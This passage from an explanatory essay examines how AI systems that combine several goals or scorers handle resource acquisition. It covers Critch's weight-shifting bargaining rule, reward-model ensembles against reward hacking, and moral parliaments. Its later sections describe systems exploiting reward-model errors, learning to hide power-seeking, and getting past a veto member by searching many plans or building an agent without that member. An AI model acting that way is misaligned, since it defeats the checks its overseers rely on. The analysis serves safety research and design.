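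The same thing can happen with an acquisition. Suppose the coalition can lease a field for two years. Each year it will see whether the river floods and then decide who uses the field. The whole field is worth 30 a year to either member and half is worth 20. Floods don't affect these values. The gardener thinks the river will flood each year with probability 0.8, the librarian thinks 0.2, and both treat the years as independent. If they start with weights of 0.5 each, Critch's rule gives these results:

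| What the coalition has seen | Gardener's weight | Librarian's weight | Gardener's share of the weight | Who uses the field that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1: flood | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 80% | Gardener |
| Year 1: no flood | 0.10 | 0.40 | 20% | Librarian |
| Year 2: flood both years | 0.40 × 0.8 = 0.32 | 0.10 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 94% | Gardener |
| Year 2: flood in one year only | 0.08 | 0.08 | 50% | Both, half each |
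| Year 2: no flood in either year | 0.02 | 0.32 | 6% | Librarian |

The gardener gets the whole field when its share of the weight is above 2/3, because 30 times that share is then more than the 20 the coalition would get by dividing the field.

The gardener expects the first year to be worth 0.8 × 30 = 24 and the second to be worth 0.64 × 30 + 0.32 × 20 = 25.6. The lease is therefore worth 49.6 to the gardener and, by symmetry, to the librarian. If they always divided the field equally, the lease would be worth only 40 to each.

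Now suppose the lease costs each member 45. Members who planned to divide the field would refuse it. Under Critch's rule, both accept because each expects to come out 4.6 ahead. But together they pay 90 for a field that can give them at most 70 in total, so they are certain to lose at least 20 between them. They are in effect betting on who will control the field. The lease fails the no-betting test because no shared belief could make it attractive to both.

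The theorem is still correct, because it defines an improvement by each party's own beliefs. Mongin, and Gilboa and colleagues, question this standard when beliefs conflict. Critch argues that parties who reject shifting weights will forgo mutually attractive bets, and he hopes that better bargains will persuade nations to share an AI system instead of racing to build rival ones. Accepting a bet that takes no resources to settle might be reasonable if it helps persuade them. But in the lease example, the same willingness to bet can make a coalition pay more for a resource than its members together could get from it.

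Critch also notes that the theorem doesn't identify a fair bargain, since maximising one party's utility and ignoring the other's is Pareto optimal too, and that parties might misreport their beliefs to gain influence. The theorem assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and have already revised their own in response, which is unrealistic if one has seen things the other hasn't. In that case, Critch suggests, a party might give up some of its weight in return for information.

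The rule also requires firm commitments, as did the contracts between the pizza eaters, who shared their beliefs. After a flood, the librarian would want its original weight back, and if it could veto each year's use of the field, it could refuse to hand the whole field to the gardener. If the rule holds, the loser's influence can shrink very quickly. In a longer lease, five floods in a row would give the gardener 1,024 times the librarian's weight in every later decision, including those unrelated to the river.

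Critch notes that such an agent behaves as if it might learn from observation which utility function is correct. He suggests that a person made up of several outlooks, each with its own beliefs and values, might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question. But the gardener's success in predicting floods is not evidence that gardens matter more than libraries.

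## Reward-model ensembles and moral parliaments

Some AI systems are designed to combine several goals, or several judgements about one goal, so that a single mistake can't determine what the system does. Whether disagreement among a system's members also limits resource acquisition depends on how each member scores an acquisition and on the rule that combines their scores.

### Several scorers for one goal

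Developers often train language models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns from their choices to score answers. The developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. But a reward model only approximates what people want, and some answers score highly because of its mistakes. Researchers call exploiting these mistakes *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation*.

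A *reward-model ensemble* consists of several reward models that score the same answers. If their mistakes differ, an answer that one of them overrates may still get low scores from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores R₁, …, Rₖ:

- the mean, (R₁ + … + Rₖ)/k
- the minimum, which is the lowest of the scores
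- the mean minus a disagreement penalty, λ × variance

The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose three scorers rate plans for a coalition. A modest plan, which uses only what the coalition already has, scores (0.5, 0.6, 0.5). A plan that starts by acquiring resources scores (0.7, 0.8, 0.6). The table also shows what happens if the third scorer gives the acquiring plan only 0.2.

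| Rule | Modest plan | Acquiring plan, third score 0.6 | Acquiring plan, third score 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.533 | 0.700 | 0.567 |
| Minimum | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| Mean minus variance (λ = 1) | 0.531 | 0.693 | 0.498 |

When all three scorers rate the acquiring plan highest, all three rules select it. If the third scorer gives it 0.2 instead, the mean still selects it, but the minimum rejects it. The disagreement penalty also rejects it if λ is above 0.5.

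None of these rules is the same as a unanimity rule. With λ above 37.5, the penalty would block a Pareto improvement by rejecting the acquiring plan even though every scorer scores it higher, because their scores for it are slightly further apart. The minimum can instead accept a plan that a unanimity rule would reject. If the acquiring plan scored (0.7, 0.55, 0.6), the minimum would rise from 0.5 to 0.55, but a unanimity rule would reject the plan because the second scorer's score would fall from 0.6 to 0.55.

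The minimum also depends on each scorer's zero point. Reward models learn from comparisons, which determine only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Suppose the third scorer, which gives the modest plan 0.5 and the acquiring plan 0.2, adds 0.4 to both. It still scores the modest plan 0.3 higher, but the modest plan's scores are now (0.5, 0.6, 0.9) and the acquiring plan's are (0.7, 0.8, 0.6), so the acquiring plan has the higher minimum. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reduce this problem by adding a training term that pulls the sum of each pair of answers' scores towards zero.

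Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can put more weight on the lowest scores but pays a cost for departing from equal weights. A number β sets the cost. The combined score is then

−β × ln[(e^(−R₁/β) + … + e^(−Rₖ/β))/k].

If β is very large, the penalty keeps the adversary from changing the weights, and the result is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, and the result is the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula gives the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, which is the disagreement penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

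With β = 1, the acquiring plan with a third score of 0.2 gets 0.531, narrowly losing to the modest plan's 0.532. Hahami and colleagues also point out that the disagreement penalty can push a combined score below every member's score. With λ = 10, the same acquiring plan would get −0.12, although no scorer gave it less than 0.2.

### Experiments on reward hacking

Coste and colleagues wanted to find out when higher scores stop meaning better answers. Human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as their standard of quality. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained much smaller reward models on its labels. In some experiments, they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. Each ensemble had five small reward models, trained on the same data with different random seeds.

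Coste and colleagues first tested *best-of-n selection*, in which a language model writes n answers to a prompt, up to 12,500 in their tests, and the ensemble picks the one with the highest combined score. As scored by the large model, ensembles improved the final result by up to about 30 per cent over the average single reward model, and by up to about 75 per cent when some labels were wrong. They found no overoptimisation when the ensemble used the minimum score or penalised disagreement. They did find it when the ensemble used the mean score and some labels were wrong, and they note that a single exaggerated score can raise the mean.

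They then trained the language model itself on the combined scores. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced overoptimisation, but eliminating it also required a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be twenty times as large, and the answers were noticeably worse.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and more varied ensembles. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then turned each model into five reward models for every task. This let them compare ensembles built from different pretrained models with ensembles built from a single one.

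On one task, the reward models chose the best of several summaries of a Reddit post. A larger reward model then compared the chosen summary with one the language model produced without selection. The chosen summary won 90 per cent of the time when the ensemble's members were pretrained separately, 87.3 per cent when they shared pretraining, and 85.3 per cent on average with a single reward model. These figures are for the largest reward models used in the ensembles, with each ensemble's scores averaged. Overall, taking the minimum score did worse than the other rules for combining scores.

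Even the more varied ensembles failed in some ways. After the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, about half its answers contained lists, compared with about 8 per cent in the human preference data. Training for good summaries doubled their length. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and less specific, with fewer numbers. The ensembles' members made similar mistakes, so combining them didn't prevent these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training moved the answers far from the examples the reward models had learned from, and that the members then all extrapolated in the same wrong way.

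### Mistakes that every scorer shares

Better models may not solve this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable language models make more similar mistakes, even after accounting for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much shared errors matter. Suppose J scorers have errors with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ. The variance of their mean error is

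σ² × (1 + (J − 1)ρ)/J,

so they are worth only J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent scorers. In one of their audits, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.56. Averaging four independent scorers would halve the typical error. Averaging these four reduces it by only about 18 per cent.

They also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the scores alone. The scores 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6 fit a plan whose true value is 0.7, with errors of 0, 0.1 and −0.1, as well as they fit a plan whose true value is 0.3, with errors of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The scorers disagree by the same amount in both cases, so a disagreement penalty would be the same for both plans. Telling them apart requires outside evidence or further assumptions about the errors.

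Afrin and Shihab tested several rules for combining the scores of five reward models, using each rule to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 maths problems. Choosing by the mean score gave a correct answer to 10 per cent of the problems, and choosing by the minimum gave 10.8 per cent, a difference of one problem. No rule reliably beat the mean. Using all five reward models instead of one raised the share of correct answers by 2.8 percentage points on average. The small language model that wrote the answers was right only about 3 per cent of the time, so stronger models might give different results.

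Ensembles also take a lot of computing power. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) says they require too much to be practical for large language models during training, and proposes a single reward model that estimates its own uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares several ways of estimating uncertainty, notes that some developers reduce the computation by giving all the members one pretrained model and training only small additions to it. The results of Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that sharing a pretrained model also makes the members' mistakes more alike.

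Another approach is to penalise unusual answers, whether or not the scorers disagree about them. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), the penalty is meant to be small for answers that are typical of the language model and large for atypical ones. This could catch some mistakes that every ensemble member shares. If applied to plans, the penalty would discourage unusual ways of building a library as well as unusual ways of acquiring resources.

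*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces a reward if the ensemble's members disagree or if the human raters do. The members of an ensemble all estimate the same thing, so if they score a plan differently, at least one of them is wrong. But the gardener and the librarian want different things, so their scores can differ without either being wrong. A coalition that treats every disagreement as a sign of error will reject some good compromises.

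### No direct test of resource-seeking

All these experiments measure how far a system exploits errors in its rewards, not whether it acquires resources. The language models wrote summaries, answered requests and solved maths problems, and had no opportunity to gain money, computing power or influence for later use.

No published experiment appears to have directly tested whether combining several reward models or objectives changes how much an agent seeks resources as a means to other goals. The closest is in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where an agent collects gold, gems and swords on a five-by-five grid. Each resource counts towards a separate objective, and the agent has to collect as much as it can while balancing the three. Because collecting resources is the task itself, the experiment can't show whether the agent would also seek resources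 that earn no reward.

Researchers could test this directly by adding a key that earns no reward itself but opens a room containing all three types, then comparing how often agents with one objective and agents with several fetch it. They could also add an objective that scores lower whenever the agent takes the key, and see which rules for combining objectives stop the agent from taking it.

The theorems of Turner and colleagues don't fill this gap, because they concern agents that optimise one reward function at a time. But there is some reason to expect several learned scorers to agree about acquisitions. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that seeking power often leads to useful results, which people reward. Punishing power-seeking when people notice it could teach a system to hide it. If several scorers learn from the same people's ratings of results,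 they may all overrate plans that get useful results by acquiring too much.

Shared training could also have the opposite effect. If it teaches every scorer that theft is wrong, as Thorstad expects of capable models, they will all give a low score to a plan to steal land. The experiments on list formats and summary lengths can't show which effect is stronger.

### A parliament of moral theories

A coalition can also represent one person's uncertainty about what is right. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops an idea that Bostrom suggested in 2006. The person imagines a parliament in which each moral theory they find plausible has a number of delegates proportional to the person's *credence* in it, which is how probable they think it is. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides.

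In their example, Kira is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40 per cent credence to a theory that counts only human welfare and so permits only the pie, which she would enjoy most. She gives 30 per cent to a theory that also counts the welfare of pigs but not clams, which permits only the linguine. She gives 10 per cent to a theory that counts the welfare of all animals, which permits only the curry, and the remaining 20 per cent to a rule against eating pork, which permits the linguine or the curry.

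Kira would order the pie if she followed the theory she finds most probable, and the linguine if she chose the dish most likely to be permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry, because no delegate strongly objects to it.

Their reasoning depends on the voting rule they favour, *proportional-chances voting*. After bargaining, each delegate votes for one option, and each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Ten delegates out of a hundred can therefore give an option a 10 per cent chance, so a majority has a reason to offer them something in return for their votes. Under an ordinary vote, a majority that agreed could ignore everyone else.

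Newberry and Ord don't want the person to end up with an option that hardly any delegates support. They therefore suggest that the delegates bargain and vote as if a lottery will decide, but that the option with the most votes wins. Because the parliament is imaginary, one can stipulate that the delegates don't know this.

### Gaining means before choosing ends

Suppose an AI agent gives 60 per cent credence to the theory that only human welfare matters and 40 per cent to the theory that only animal welfare matters. It has 100 units of money to donate and could earn another 50. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a common practice among philanthropists of dividing donations in proportion to their credence in the theories that recommend each charity. If the agent does this, earning the extra money raises the human-welfare share from 60 to 90 units and the animal-welfare share from 40 to 60.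 The delegates for both theories therefore want the agent to earn the money, although each would prefer to spend all of it on their own cause.

Proportional-chances voting leads to the same agreement. If the delegates never find a compromise, the human-welfare delegates have a 0.6 chance of spending the whole budget, which is worth 60 units without the extra money and 90 with it. For the animal-welfare delegates, the figures are 40 and 60. Both groups can therefore vote to earn the money now and argue later about how to spend it.

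This agreement is more secure than some of those between the gardener and the librarian. In the dispute over the yearly grant, the librarian feared that the gardener would become stronger. In a parliament, each side's number of delegates depends on credence, not on who controls the money, so earning more doesn't by itself strengthen one side.

But delegates who are misled about the voting rule can accept an acquisition that harms them. Suppose earning the money would damage a wetland, which is as bad for animal welfare as losing 15 units. The animal-welfare delegates have been led to believe they have a 0.4 chance of spending the extra 50 units. That chance is worth 20 units to them, so they expect a net gain of 5 and vote in favour. If the later vote goes ahead without a compromise, the human-welfare delegates win it by 60 to 40 and spend all the money on their own cause, leaving animal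 welfare with a loss of 15 units.

A theory that objects to acquisitions also has less power in a parliament than under a unanimity rule. Suppose 10 of 100 delegates represent a theory on which gaining power over other people is wrong, and the other 90 represent a theory that favours it. If they don't bargain, the acquisition wins the real vote by 90 to 10.

The objectors might stop the acquisition by trading votes. Suppose the acquisition is worth 1 unit to the other delegates, and a second motion, which the objectors also oppose, is worth 20. The objectors offer to support the second motion if the others vote against the acquisition. Because the others expect a lottery, they expect this trade to raise the second motion's chance from 0.9 to 1, a gain of 2 units. They would lose only 0.9 units by giving up a 0.9 chance of the acquisition, so they accept. But if the acquisition were worth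 10 units, they would lose 9 by giving it up, and they would refuse. The objectors can therefore stop acquisitions that matter little to the others, but not the most valuable ones.

Such trades are possible only if the parliament considers both motions together. Newberry and Ord point out that a parliament that decides each question separately may make a series of choices that is worse, according to every theory, than another available series. Making one decision about everything the person will ever do avoids this problem, but nobody could work out what the parliament would decide. They recommend a common-sense middle course. If the parliament votes separately on acquiring resources and on using them, the delegates can gain resources before they choose what to do with them. A single vote on both would let the animal-welfare delegates insist on a share in return for the wetland.

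Objectors would have more influence if the agent instead scored each option under each theory, weighted the scores by credence and added them up. Suppose an acquisition scores −1,000 under a theory with 1 per cent credence and 5 under all the others. The total is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05, so the agent refuses.

Newberry and Ord criticise this method because it lets improbable theories dominate if they assign enormous stakes to a decision, a problem they call *fanaticism*. The method also requires a common unit for theories that may not share one. A parliament avoids both problems by fixing each theory's power according to its credence, but this also limits the influence of a low-credence theory whose objection is correct.

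### A member that can block acquisitions

Combining several members in one system can still make harmful acquisitions less likely. Suppose each of five scorers wrongly approves 20 per cent of them. If the scorers' mistakes are independent and the system requires unanimous approval, it approves only 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 per cent. Coste and colleagues similarly argue that using the ensemble's lowest score prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member doesn't overestimate the true reward. The benefit is much smaller if mistakes are shared. If all five scorers approve the same 10 per cent of harmful acquisitions, adding more scorers that also approve these can't reduce the system's error rate below 10 per cent.

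Designers could also include a member whose purpose is to object to acquisitions, and give it a veto. This member could stop the gardener and the librarian from seizing a neighbour's land, however much they want it.

The designers still have to specify correctly what the member objects to. If it objects only when the coalition's bank balance rises, the coalition can still acquire land, borrow computing power or gain influence over the council. If it objects to anything that lets the coalition do more, it will also refuse the neighbour's two free plots and a free survey. If the member instead learns what to object to from human ratings, it may share the other members' mistakes.

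Even a small error in the specification can let a harmful plan through when the coalition searches many plans. Suppose the objecting member wrongly approves each harmful plan with a probability of 1 per cent, and these errors are independent. If the coalition considers 500 harmful plans that its other members like, the chance that at least one gets past the veto is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The other members gain from finding such a plan and have no reason to report the mistake.

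The veto also has to cover changes to the coalition. Otherwise, the gardener and the librarian could build a second agent without the objecting member and have it acquire the land. If the coalition is already acquiring resources when the member joins, a unanimity rule lets the gardener veto any attempt to stop it. To prevent this, the designers would have to make inaction the default and require unanimous consent for each new acquisition.

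If designers could describe harmful acquisitions accurately, they could also build an objection to them into an agent with a single utility function. If they instead give the objection to a separate member with a veto, they don't have to decide how heavily it should count against the other goals, but they still need an accurate description of what the member should prevent.
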